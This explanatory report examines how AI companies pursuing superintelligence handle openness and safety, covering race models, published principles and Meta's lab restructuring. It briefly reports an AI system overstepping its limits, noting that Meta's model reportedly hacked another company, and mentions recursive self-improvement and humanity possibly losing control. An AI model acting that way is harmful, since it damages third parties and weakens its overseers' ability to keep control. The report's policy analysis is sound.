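# How companies pursue superintelligence, and what it does to openness and safety practice

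## Which companies aim at superintelligence, and what openness and safety practice mean

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual work. It would exceed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as humans at most such work. Since 2024 several companies have declared superintelligence their goal, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Meta, which owns Facebook. Over the same period, leading AI companies have changed what research they publish, whom they let use their strongest models and what they promise about safety. It is hard to tell whether the goal caused those changes, because these companies also sell products, guard against theft and answer to governments.

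### What the companies mean by the words

The companies do not share one definition of either term. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than human parity because the systems must outperform people, but looser because it leaves out work that nobody pays for. According to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence*, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft instead defined AGI as AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits, at which point Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology. These are the terms as news outlets reported them in early 2025. Because this definition tests profits and not mental ability, it could include a mediocre system with enough paying customers and exclude a brilliant one that lost money.

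Definitions of superintelligence are vaguer still. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, describes "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI", which defines the term by another disputed one. They also forecast that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations, which comes closer to something measurable. Altman has since blurred the boundary between the two terms, telling an interviewer in December 2024, in remarks quoted by Time, that there would be "a long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence.

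Meta's executives have used "superintelligence" in different senses. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in 2025 of a personal superintelligence that "knows us deeply" and helps each of its users to reach their own goals. That describes a service to a customer, and a very good assistant might qualify without outperforming any scientist. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, used the same word in November 2026 for something "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Wang also wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of it. Companies that say they aim at superintelligence, and even executives of the same company, may therefore be describing quite different projects.

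### Who has declared the aim

OpenAI adopted superintelligence as a goal gradually. Its Charter covers only AGI. In the 2023 document, the company already explained why it was building superintelligence, but it stated the goal most clearly in January 2025. Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond that, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Five months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he called OpenAI "before anything else" a superintelligence research company.

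OpenAI still aims at superintelligence, but its later statements are more guarded. In April 2026 it again described its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, although Euronews (2026) judged that the new principles gave AGI less weight than the Charter had. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the plan, as Constantin (2026) summarised it in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI labs would agree on the limits together and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

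In a memo of 30 June 2025, which Fortune (2025) obtained, Zuckerberg gathered Meta's AI teams into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. A month later he set out its purpose in a public letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which Sutskever founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, goes further, with superintelligence as its only declared goal. Its website describes a "straight-shot" laboratory, free of product cycles and short-term commercial pressure.

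In September 2025, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, told its annual cloud conference that AGI was a starting point and artificial superintelligence was the goal. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team and a programme of "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant very advanced systems that stay within set limits and serve people.

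Anthropic and Google DeepMind are hard to classify because both seem to expect to build something like superintelligence, but neither has adopted the word to describe its goal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its mission is to help the world pass safely through the transition to transformative AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the phrase "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel laureate across most fields, which comes close to superintelligence as defined above. Google DeepMind speaks mainly of building AGI responsibly. In 2023 its researchers proposed a scale of AGI levels with superintelligence at the top, defined as a system that outperforms every human, but they did not make that level the company's stated goal.

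### The reasons they give

In 2023 OpenAI's founders gave two reasons for building superintelligence. They expected it to lead to a much better world, with faster growth and help on problems that people have failed to solve alone. They also thought it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop others from building it, because the rewards are enormous, the cost falls each year, more groups keep joining, and a ban would need something like a global surveillance regime. Any developer can use this second argument to conclude that, since someone will build superintelligence anyway, its own work adds little danger and perhaps reduces it.

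In his 2025 letter, Zuckerberg reports that Meta's AI systems have begun to improve themselves, though slowly. He more or less takes the arrival of superintelligence for granted and focuses on what people will direct it towards. He writes that others in the industry, whom he doesn't name, want to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on a dole. Meta instead wants to give each person their own superintelligence. This vision suits Meta's business. Zuckerberg expects people to spend less time in productivity software, which Meta's rivals sell. He also expects people's main computing devices to be glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears, and Meta sells such glasses.

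A year later Zuckerberg turned this preference into a theory of safety. He previewed it in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, summarised in Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). The full version followed on 10 August 2026 in a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people hold conflicting values, but that people and institutions with competing interests check one another. In his example, someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer would win cases they ought to lose, but courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. He reasons the same way about computer security and business competition, and concludes that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however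 responsible their motives. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

The analogy with lawyers works where attack and defence grow together, which may not always happen. Zuckerberg grants that biological weapons call for "additional humility", and proposes to adjust if harmful examples begin to emerge. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that adjusting afterwards is no remedy for an engineered pandemic, and that Zuckerberg has replaced the question of whether people can control these systems with that of who owns them. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, made a similar complaint to Chan and Ortutay (2026) for *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. He pointed out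 that Meta's model had recently hacked another company.

Zuckerberg describes how the balance could fail through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Such a system might get a hundred times more intelligence from each gigawatt of power, he writes, and so outweigh everyone else combined. His remedy is for companies that favour wide distribution to build a great deal of computing capacity, use enough of it for self-improvement to stay competitive, and commit the large majority to goals that people choose. This remedy relies on the companies' restraint, which fits poorly with a theory of checks and balances.

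The essay may not reveal Meta's motives. The Platformer columnist, who discloses that their fiancé works at Anthropic, notes that its proposals match Meta's commercial interests: quicker approval for data centres, looser rules on training data, and legal protection for distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The argument could still be right, but Zuckerberg would have had reason to publish it whether or not he believed it.

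Altman (2026) also warned about concentrated power in *Our principles*, four months before Zuckerberg's essay. He wrote that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or people would hold power in a decentralised way, and that the second was much better. In June 2025 he had proposed making superintelligence cheap and widely available, but only after solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act reliably on what people really want. Zuckerberg sees wide distribution as a large part of the solution itself. Both men say they want everyone to have superintelligence, but their companies differ in what they give away.

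### Three kinds of openness

A company can be "open" in at least three ways. It can publish the research papers and code that explain how its systems work. It can give people access to its models. And it can disclose what it knows about those models, including their abilities, their failures and the dangers it has found in testing.

Access depends largely on who holds the model's weights. In practice, a language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's output. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without asking the company, retrain it for another purpose or remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take the file back. A model has open weights if the public can download this file. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released with open weights in August 2026, has 30 billion weights and runs on a personal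 computer. Companies often call such models open source, although they may keep the training data and code private.

With a closed model, the company keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model only through its own service, if at all. It may limit access further by giving the model only to selected organisations (restricted release) or by using it only for its own work (internal deployment). A company can keep tight control of a closed model even when very many people use it. ChatGPT, for example, has hundreds of millions of users, who have never had the weights of the models OpenAI sells through it.

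Companies often disclose the dangers of their models through a safety framework, a published document on how they will test for and respond to catastrophic risks. In it, a company names abilities that could do great harm, such as breaking into computer systems. It commits to testing new models for these abilities and to adding stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level. Safety practice is what the company then does, including the tests it runs, the protections it adds, and the releases it delays. It can conflict with openness, since the precaution is sometimes to hold back a model.

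A company can therefore become less open in some ways and more open in others at the same time. In 2018, when OpenAI published most of its research, it wrote in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this publishing in future, while making it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. In the summer of 2026, it announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework, and it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet new security rules. As a result, fewer people could use Astra, but the public learned more about the danger.

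It also matters who a company is open to. Zuckerberg proposes that labs give the US government versions of new models that are still in training, so that officials can repair vulnerable systems before the public release. This would make labs more open only to the government.

### Why it is hard to say what closed a company

A company that stops releasing its model weights may believe that a model developed in pursuit of superintelligence is too dangerous to release, or it may want to keep the model's help with AI research for itself. But it may also have seen rivals copy its methods, or found that customers will not pay for what they can download. It may fear hackers, or it may be fighting a lawsuit over its training data, in which case its lawyers will advise it to disclose as little as possible. In any of these cases, the company can mention safety in its announcement without lying.

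Meta's case shows how hard it is to separate safety motives from commercial ones. In the 2025 letter Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing the new risks of superintelligence. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, read this as a possible retreat from Zuckerberg's 2024 case for open source. But Meta had also, as Chan and Ortutay observe, struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of which had taken an open-source approach. In his 2026 essay Zuckerberg wrote that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", because competitors absorb innovations within months. A company would have that reason for secrecy even if it were not pursuing superintelligence. In the same essay he announced that Meta would resume releasing some open models. Meta's aim was the same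 in July 2025 and August 2026, but its policy on releasing weights tightened and then partly relaxed, so the aim alone cannot explain the policy.

Other cases help separate the motives. OpenAI hesitated to release the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, years before ChatGPT and before the company had declared any aim beyond AGI. Altman now attributes the hesitation to uncertainty about the effects on society and calls the worry misplaced. If his account is right, fear of harm can lead a company to withhold a model even if it has no large product business or superintelligence strategy. SSI was already pursuing superintelligence but had no revenue when investors valued it at $30 billion in March 2025, so it could hardly have been keeping secrets to protect its sales. It still had competitors, and Meta tried to buy it that year.

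Alibaba says it is pursuing superintelligence and has released the weights of many of its Qwen models, which counts against any simple rule that this pursuit makes a company less open. But Alibaba is an imperfect test, because a company that trails the American leaders can win users by giving models away. It would also help to examine companies that build strong models without seeking superintelligence. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both keep their leading models closed, but they are poor comparisons because they may be pursuing much the same thing under another name. Firms that sell AI for narrower purposes would be better. If they have also grown more secretive at a similar pace, commercial or security concerns probably explain most of the change.

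The kind of information or access a company restricts is also evidence of why it is becoming less open. A company worried about rivals has reason to hide its training methods but keep selling access as widely as it can. One worried about theft or misuse has reason to guard its weights and restrict dangerous features, but much less reason to hide the results of its safety tests. A new law should affect all the companies it covers at about the same time, whatever their ambitions. The pursuit of superintelligence shows most distinctively in how a company uses its models internally. Altman wrote in 2025 that perhaps nothing about advanced AI is as significant as its use in speeding up AI research, and a company that values a model chiefly for that purpose has reason to use it internally and release it late or never. The best single sign that this aim was itself making a company less open would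 be a widening gap between the models it uses internally and those it offers to customers, if no security problem, legal order or shortage of computing power explained the gap.

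## Why aiming at superintelligence can reward secrecy and haste

A company that expects the first builder of superintelligence to gain a lasting advantage has a reason to hurry that an ordinary software firm lacks. Economists and philosophers have used simple mathematical models to work out how strong that reason is. The models leave out most of what companies do daily, but they show which beliefs would lead a company to cut safety work or hide its research. Their results conflict on whether more openness would help.

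### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first true AI, which it assumes would be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

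A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. Even without hatred, a company would have a high e if it expected the winner to take the whole market or thought a rival would abuse the power. Aiming at superintelligence probably raises e, because it encourages the belief that whoever comes second loses everything.

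Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D (Δ in the paper). If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − D. Winning that way gives the follower an expected payoff of just under s − D. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e), since the leader succeeds with probability s. The follower therefore does better by undercutting the leader when s − D > s(1 − e), that is, when s > D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to undercut it, so it chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1.

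With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 0.6. If the leader tried for 0.6, the follower could win with safety just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by holding back. If the enmity e is halved to 0.25, the leader can raise its safety to 0.8, and the probability of disaster falls to 0.2. When e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

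At e = 0.5, this result gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If the follower could make a binding promise not to undercut the leader, the leader would choose complete safety, and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5.

Under the same formula, the leader has a reason to keep its methods secret. If it publishes them and the follower closes half the gap, D falls from 0.2 to 0.1. With e still at 0.5, the leader's safety drops to 0.2, and both teams' expected payoffs halve. Catching up partway hurts even the follower, because it still doesn't win and the leader has become more reckless. A leader could therefore keep its methods secret out of sincere concern for safety, though one that cared only about winning would keep them secret too.

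Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A higher µ always lowers the risk, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team's average lead over the second is µ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams. With µ and e both at 1, going from two teams to five halves the average lead, from a third to a sixth, and raises the probability of disaster from 67% to 83%.

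The risk of disaster also depends on what teams know about their own and each other's capability. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give no risk if the teams know nobody's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if all capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When all capabilities are public, the winner cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often. If skill and enmity both count for little, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, although complete ignorance is still safest. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

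### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made something close to the promise that would help both teams in the 2013 model. It was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. In the model's terms, OpenAI was declaring that its enmity towards a careful rival was close to zero. The Charter suggested that the typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. It also said OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI.

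OpenAI's promise to stand aside for a rival was weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI would itself judge whether the rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close to success, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. One company's promise also wouldn't end a race among several. If the second-placed team stands aside, the leader can be more cautious, but only as much as its lead over the third team allows.

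OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. The promise does not appear in the principles that Altman published in April 2026, as Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Altman instead expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This covers more kinds of cooperation than the Charter did, but it does not specify what would trigger them or commit anyone to give way.

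Altman promises in the same document to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he doesn't explain why he left this one out. Commercial pressure could explain it, since by 2026 OpenAI had far more customers and investors to disappoint by stepping aside. OpenAI may also have believed that no rival deserved the help. The promise would have mattered only when a rival was about to win, which is also when it would have been hardest to keep.

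The Charter treated openness as several separate choices when it predicted that OpenAI would publish less but that sharing safety research would matter more. A co-author of the race model had argued for this approach a year earlier.

### Openness about what?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom concluded that almost any increase in openness would probably do good in the near term, mainly by spreading useful technology. He worried about the final stages of developing superintelligence, when the effects of openness depend on what a company shares.

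Sharing scientific findings and source code worries him most. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. Suppose that making a finished system controllable takes another six months. A developer with a comfortable lead can spend those months on it, but a developer in a close race would lose the lead to someone less careful by doing so. The same applies if the safe version of a system is much slower than the unsafe one. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

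Bostrom weighs this against the risk, which openness reduces, that a small group will capture the benefits of superintelligence. But he doubts that competition among many AI systems would keep any one of them in check, a claim Zuckerberg would make nine years later. The systems might not stay under human control. Openness might also make them more alike, since developers could reuse the same code, and they could then all share a flaw.

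Bostrom thinks openness about safety methods is "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. Outside researchers may be better placed to find dangers, because a developer can fool itself more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, which it can test more directly. He also mostly favors openness about goals and plans. Rivals who expect to share in a winner's success have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed, which amounts to lowering e.

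He is less sure about disclosing capabilities. If a company discloses what its systems can do, society can prepare and a government can see when to step in or even take over the project. But rivals also learn how close the race is, which tends to increase the danger in the 2013 model.

Findings that a company publishes many years before superintelligence will probably have spread anyway by the time the race gets close, so early openness gives up little advantage. A company could therefore start open and close later, which is roughly what OpenAI forecast for itself. Bostrom points out that if a company can stop sharing whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of superintelligence.

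Secrecy also has disadvantages for the company itself. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a secretive company may find it harder to hire them. A company may also profit from giving software away if that increases demand for something else it sells. These commercial motives could keep a company fairly open even if its executives accepted everything Bostrom says about the final stage of the race.

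### Putting numbers on the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to estimate how much faster companies would go when competing than under a common rule. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which is close to superintelligence. Each lab divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and capability research (training stronger models). Gan's "research share" is the percentage of a lab's computing power that goes to capability research, excluding safety research.

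Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability better prepared, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger at that level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Arriving early improves a lab's chances, but a lab one year ahead of two level rivals still wins the prize only 55% of the time.

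Gan's main example has three labs. He assumes that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, and that the probability of catastrophe is 75%. The last two figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose 50%. Because he assumes that figure, the model can't show that real labs race this hard. It can be used to calculate what the same labs would do under different incentives.

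| Three labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Time to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing for the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row is the research share that would be best for the three labs together. It leaves out what customers gain and what the rest of society would lose in a catastrophe.

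To explain the gap, Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% a month is enough, which is the rate at which the labs prefer earlier profits to later ones. These percentages refer to the hazard added up over the whole race, not to the final probability of catastrophe. A racing lab requires about 8.3%. Impatience again accounts for 0.25 of this. Another 0.5 is due to the fact that a lab that speeds up alone gets the full saving in time but adds only a third of the danger that all three would add by speeding up together. The remaining 7.5 comes from competition, since each month's lead takes some chance of winning away from rivals.

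In this example the contest makes labs rush, but that finding depends heavily on the assumed danger. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest explains less than half of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, on Gan's averaged measure. Below about 12%, impatience and disregard for the shared danger would be enough, even without the contest, to make labs spend more than half their computing power on capability research. A company that thinks superintelligence is fairly safe might therefore hurry for much the same reasons as any other business.

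In Gan's model, one careful lab can do little to slow the race. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. Safety work also helps less than one might hope. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs respond by putting 75% of their computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to about 54%.

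Gan's most surprising result is that openness can lead labs to slow down. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all three work from one shared frontier. A lab that does more research then advances its rivals as much as itself, so it can't improve its chance of winning the prize and loses that private reason to speed up. It also loses the advantage of speeding up alone. Its extra research still adds only a third of the danger of a general speed-up, but now brings the finish closer by only a third as much. The lab therefore weighs danger against time just as the common rule would, and on average labs cut their research share to the same 0.06%.

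Gan calls this arrangement "open source", but it involves much more openness than releasing a model's weights, which a company may do months after it began using the model itself. He notes that any delay restores some of the head start, that labs could keep some research private, and that his model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also read the findings. The result therefore gives little support to companies that release open weights while developing stronger models in private.

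### Why the models disagree

The two models disagree most clearly when labs are exactly level. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, D is then 0, so for any enmity above 0 the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain. Under full sharing in Gan's model, level labs slow almost to a halt. The results differ because a team in the 2013 model can jump ahead by dropping a precaution and keep the whole advantage, while Gan's labs can't jump ahead because every advance reaches their rivals at once.

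Bostrom's open developers are more like the teams of 2013. They have similar algorithms, but any of them can still add a final step in private and win. If he is right, the worst arrangement may be partial openness, in which companies publish enough to keep their rivals close but can still pull ahead in secret. Real companies publish some of their work and keep some models unreleased, so they are closer to this arrangement than to either extreme.

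The models also differ on whether companies should know how far their rivals have got. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is great enough, both firms may stay level with safety knowledge, because each knows that if it sped up, the other would too. A firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms cannot sustain restraint if the rival's response is delayed too long.

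Knowing about rivals therefore makes Fudenberg and Koh's race safer, whereas it usually makes the 2013 race more dangerous. The 2013 teams choose their precautions once and can't react to one another, so they learn only how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use the same knowledge to hold each other to a slower pace. Their race seems closer to the situation of today's companies, which release new models every few months and watch each other's releases.

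Even then, restraint is fragile. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, racing and restraint are both stable, and both firms would be better off with restraint. But if its rival always races, the leader earns about 1.5% less by slowing down for a while than by continuing to race, and that small loss is enough to keep it racing. When the danger is low, restraint can't last. Whether firms hold back therefore depends heavily on their estimates of the danger. The model assumes that they agree on these estimates, although Zuckerberg and his rivals plainly don't.

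Real companies depart from the models' assumptions in other ways. The 2013 race has a single finish and no earnings before it, but AI companies earn money from every model they sell. Gan leaves that revenue out of his labs' decisions. Including it could slow the labs down, because computing power spent on research can't serve paying customers, or speed them up, because better models attract more customers. Precautions don't always slow companies down either, since business customers may prefer a model they can trust with their data.

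A short lead may also be worth less than companies think. In Gan's example, the two-month lead that Zuckerberg values highly raises a lab's chance of winning the prize against two equally matched rivals from 33% to only 37%. A short lead could justify great risks only if a company expected something much more decisive, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. The belief that a short lead could become a runaway advantage is probably the main thing that pursuing superintelligence adds to ordinary competition.

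All three race models also treat competition mainly as a source of danger. OpenAI argued in November 2026 that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. Bostrom takes that last benefit seriously, but the formulas don't include it, so they can't show whether a slower race among fewer companies would be better overall.

Still, some people inside the companies describe a position much like the one in the models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports a growing view among AI companies' leaders and scientists that no single lab can safely slow the race by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Such statements are evidence that the pressure is real, although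 a company that wants to keep going also has reason to say it can't stop alone.

Unlike the teams of 2013, companies can talk to each other and sign agreements. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways they could cooperate, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tried joint safety testing in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have a voluntary arrangement for sharing information. But American regulators may see an agreement between competitors to slow down as an illegal restriction of output, and Felstead argues that even the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from cooperating. Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on what the law allows.

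## How companies organise research toward superintelligence

If AI companies can't easily agree to slow down together, much depends on how each uses its own staff and computing power. Gan's race model reduces that choice to one number, the share of computing power used for research. In a real company, several groups influence the choice, and they often want different things.

### From an idea to the main model

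Work on a frontier model builds up to a core training run, in which a company uses much of its computing power for weeks or months to set the weights of one large model. Most labs then train the model further by reinforcement learning, which means giving it tasks and strengthening whatever behaviour scores well. Because a core run is so expensive, researchers try most ideas on smaller models first. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers usually design an improvement, write tests to measure its effect, build the software to try it at scale, watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add it to the core run if it succeeds. A failure at any step can delay all the others.

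Companies usually divide this work among several teams. One team runs the core training, while exploratory researchers look for ideas that may take years to become useful. Engineers keep the data centres and training software working, and product teams build the finished model into products. All of these teams need chips, and the company also needs chips to serve its customers, so someone senior has to decide how to divide them between the next model, speculative research and current users.

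Companies rarely show how they make these decisions, but OpenAI has given one example. On 7 August 2026, it began requiring researchers to use more secure research environments to run Astra, a model that might have reached OpenAI's "critical" level for hacking. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI thinks its researchers partly switched to work that the new rules didn't cover. Restricting one dangerous model may therefore greatly slow work on that model without slowing the company's overall research much.

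### Meta starts again

Meta used to keep exploratory research and product models further apart. FAIR, its research laboratory, dates from 2013 and became known for open science. Its PyTorch software became a standard tool for training neural networks, and OpenAI adopted it. A separate generative AI group built the later Llama language models, which Meta released with open weights.

Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's leaders also had doubts about Behemoth, a larger model, and delayed it. In May, according to press reports, Meta split its generative AI group into one team for products and another for the underlying models, an arrangement that lasted about a month.

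Zuckerberg had already begun asking outsiders for advice. One was Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports the story as the two men told it on a podcast in October 2026. They spoke for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Zuckerberg recalled that the memo's first principle was "talent density", the idea that a lab needs few people if they are good enough, and the second was a willingness to start from scratch. Both men have an interest in making the decision sound well planned, but their account fits what Meta did next.

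In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, without voting rights, and Wang became Meta's chief AI officer. Press reports suggested that Meta limited its role in Scale to avoid scrutiny from American competition regulators. Zuckerberg recruited researchers personally, and The New York Times reported offers of $1 million to $100 million to staff at OpenAI and Google. According to The Wall Street Journal, some people he approached hesitated because they doubted Meta's AI, didn't know how the restructuring would end, or saw a conflict over strategy with Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and FAIR's first director.

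The memo of 30 June that created Meta Superintelligence Labs named eleven new hires. It put Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, in charge of products. In August Meta reorganised again, into four groups:

- TBD Lab, under Wang, trains the large language models.
- FAIR does exploratory research.
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, builds the models into consumer services.
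- MSL Infra runs the computing systems on which the others depend.

In a memo that reached the press, Wang wrote that Meta would use many of FAIR's ideas in TBD Lab's larger training runs. This gave FAIR a clearer route into Meta's main model. It also made FAIR a supplier to another team, so its managers could more easily ask what a line of research would contribute to the next model.

On 22 October 2025 Meta cut 600 jobs from the division, about a fifth of its roughly 3,000 staff. The cuts fell on FAIR, products and infrastructure but spared TBD Lab, according to press accounts. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. LeCun left on 20 November to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which is developing systems that learn how the world behaves. He had long argued that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence, so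 he would have had a scientific reason to leave Meta, which was betting on them, however it was structured. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* noted in spring 2026 that his company had raised more than $1 billion in its first funding round.

Meta Superintelligence Labs has kept the same four groups since then. Its first months of model-building went badly. Transformer relayed reports that Meta had postponed its next model, code-named Avocado, to at least May 2026 because it did worse in internal tests than a Google model from the previous November. Executives had reportedly discussed renting Google's model to run Meta's own products. Meta released the division's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April. In October, more than 15 months after the reorganisation began, it released Muse Wonder, the division's first model that Meta calls frontier-class.

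These results are better than Llama 4's, but it is hard to attribute them to how the lab is organised, since Meta also expects to raise capital spending from $72.2 billion in 2025 to between $130 billion and $145 billion in 2026. Wang said on the podcast that Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, took him aside many times to warn that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Under that pressure, even a lab named after superintelligence has to produce good models on a commercial schedule. Meta's assistant app, also called Muse, passed 2.5 million downloads about two weeks after its launch in September 2026, and successes like that probably help secure the division's position within Meta.

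Researchers have continued to join and leave Meta. Andrew Tulloch joined from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025 and was leaving within a year. According to Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta launched Muse and its new open models. Two weeks earlier, Luke Metz had arrived from OpenAI, which Metz had rejoined only that year after working at Thinking Machines Lab, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. Such moves limit how much a company can keep secret by not publishing its methods, because a researcher who has worked for three rivals in a year or two knows a good deal about how all of them train their models.

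### A lab with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) does research without making products, so its researchers don't compete with customers for chips or work to launch dates. In July 2026 LinkedIn listed 33 people as working there, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), a report on the company's deal with the chipmaker Nvidia. SSI had by then raised about $7 billion, or more than $200 million for each person listed.

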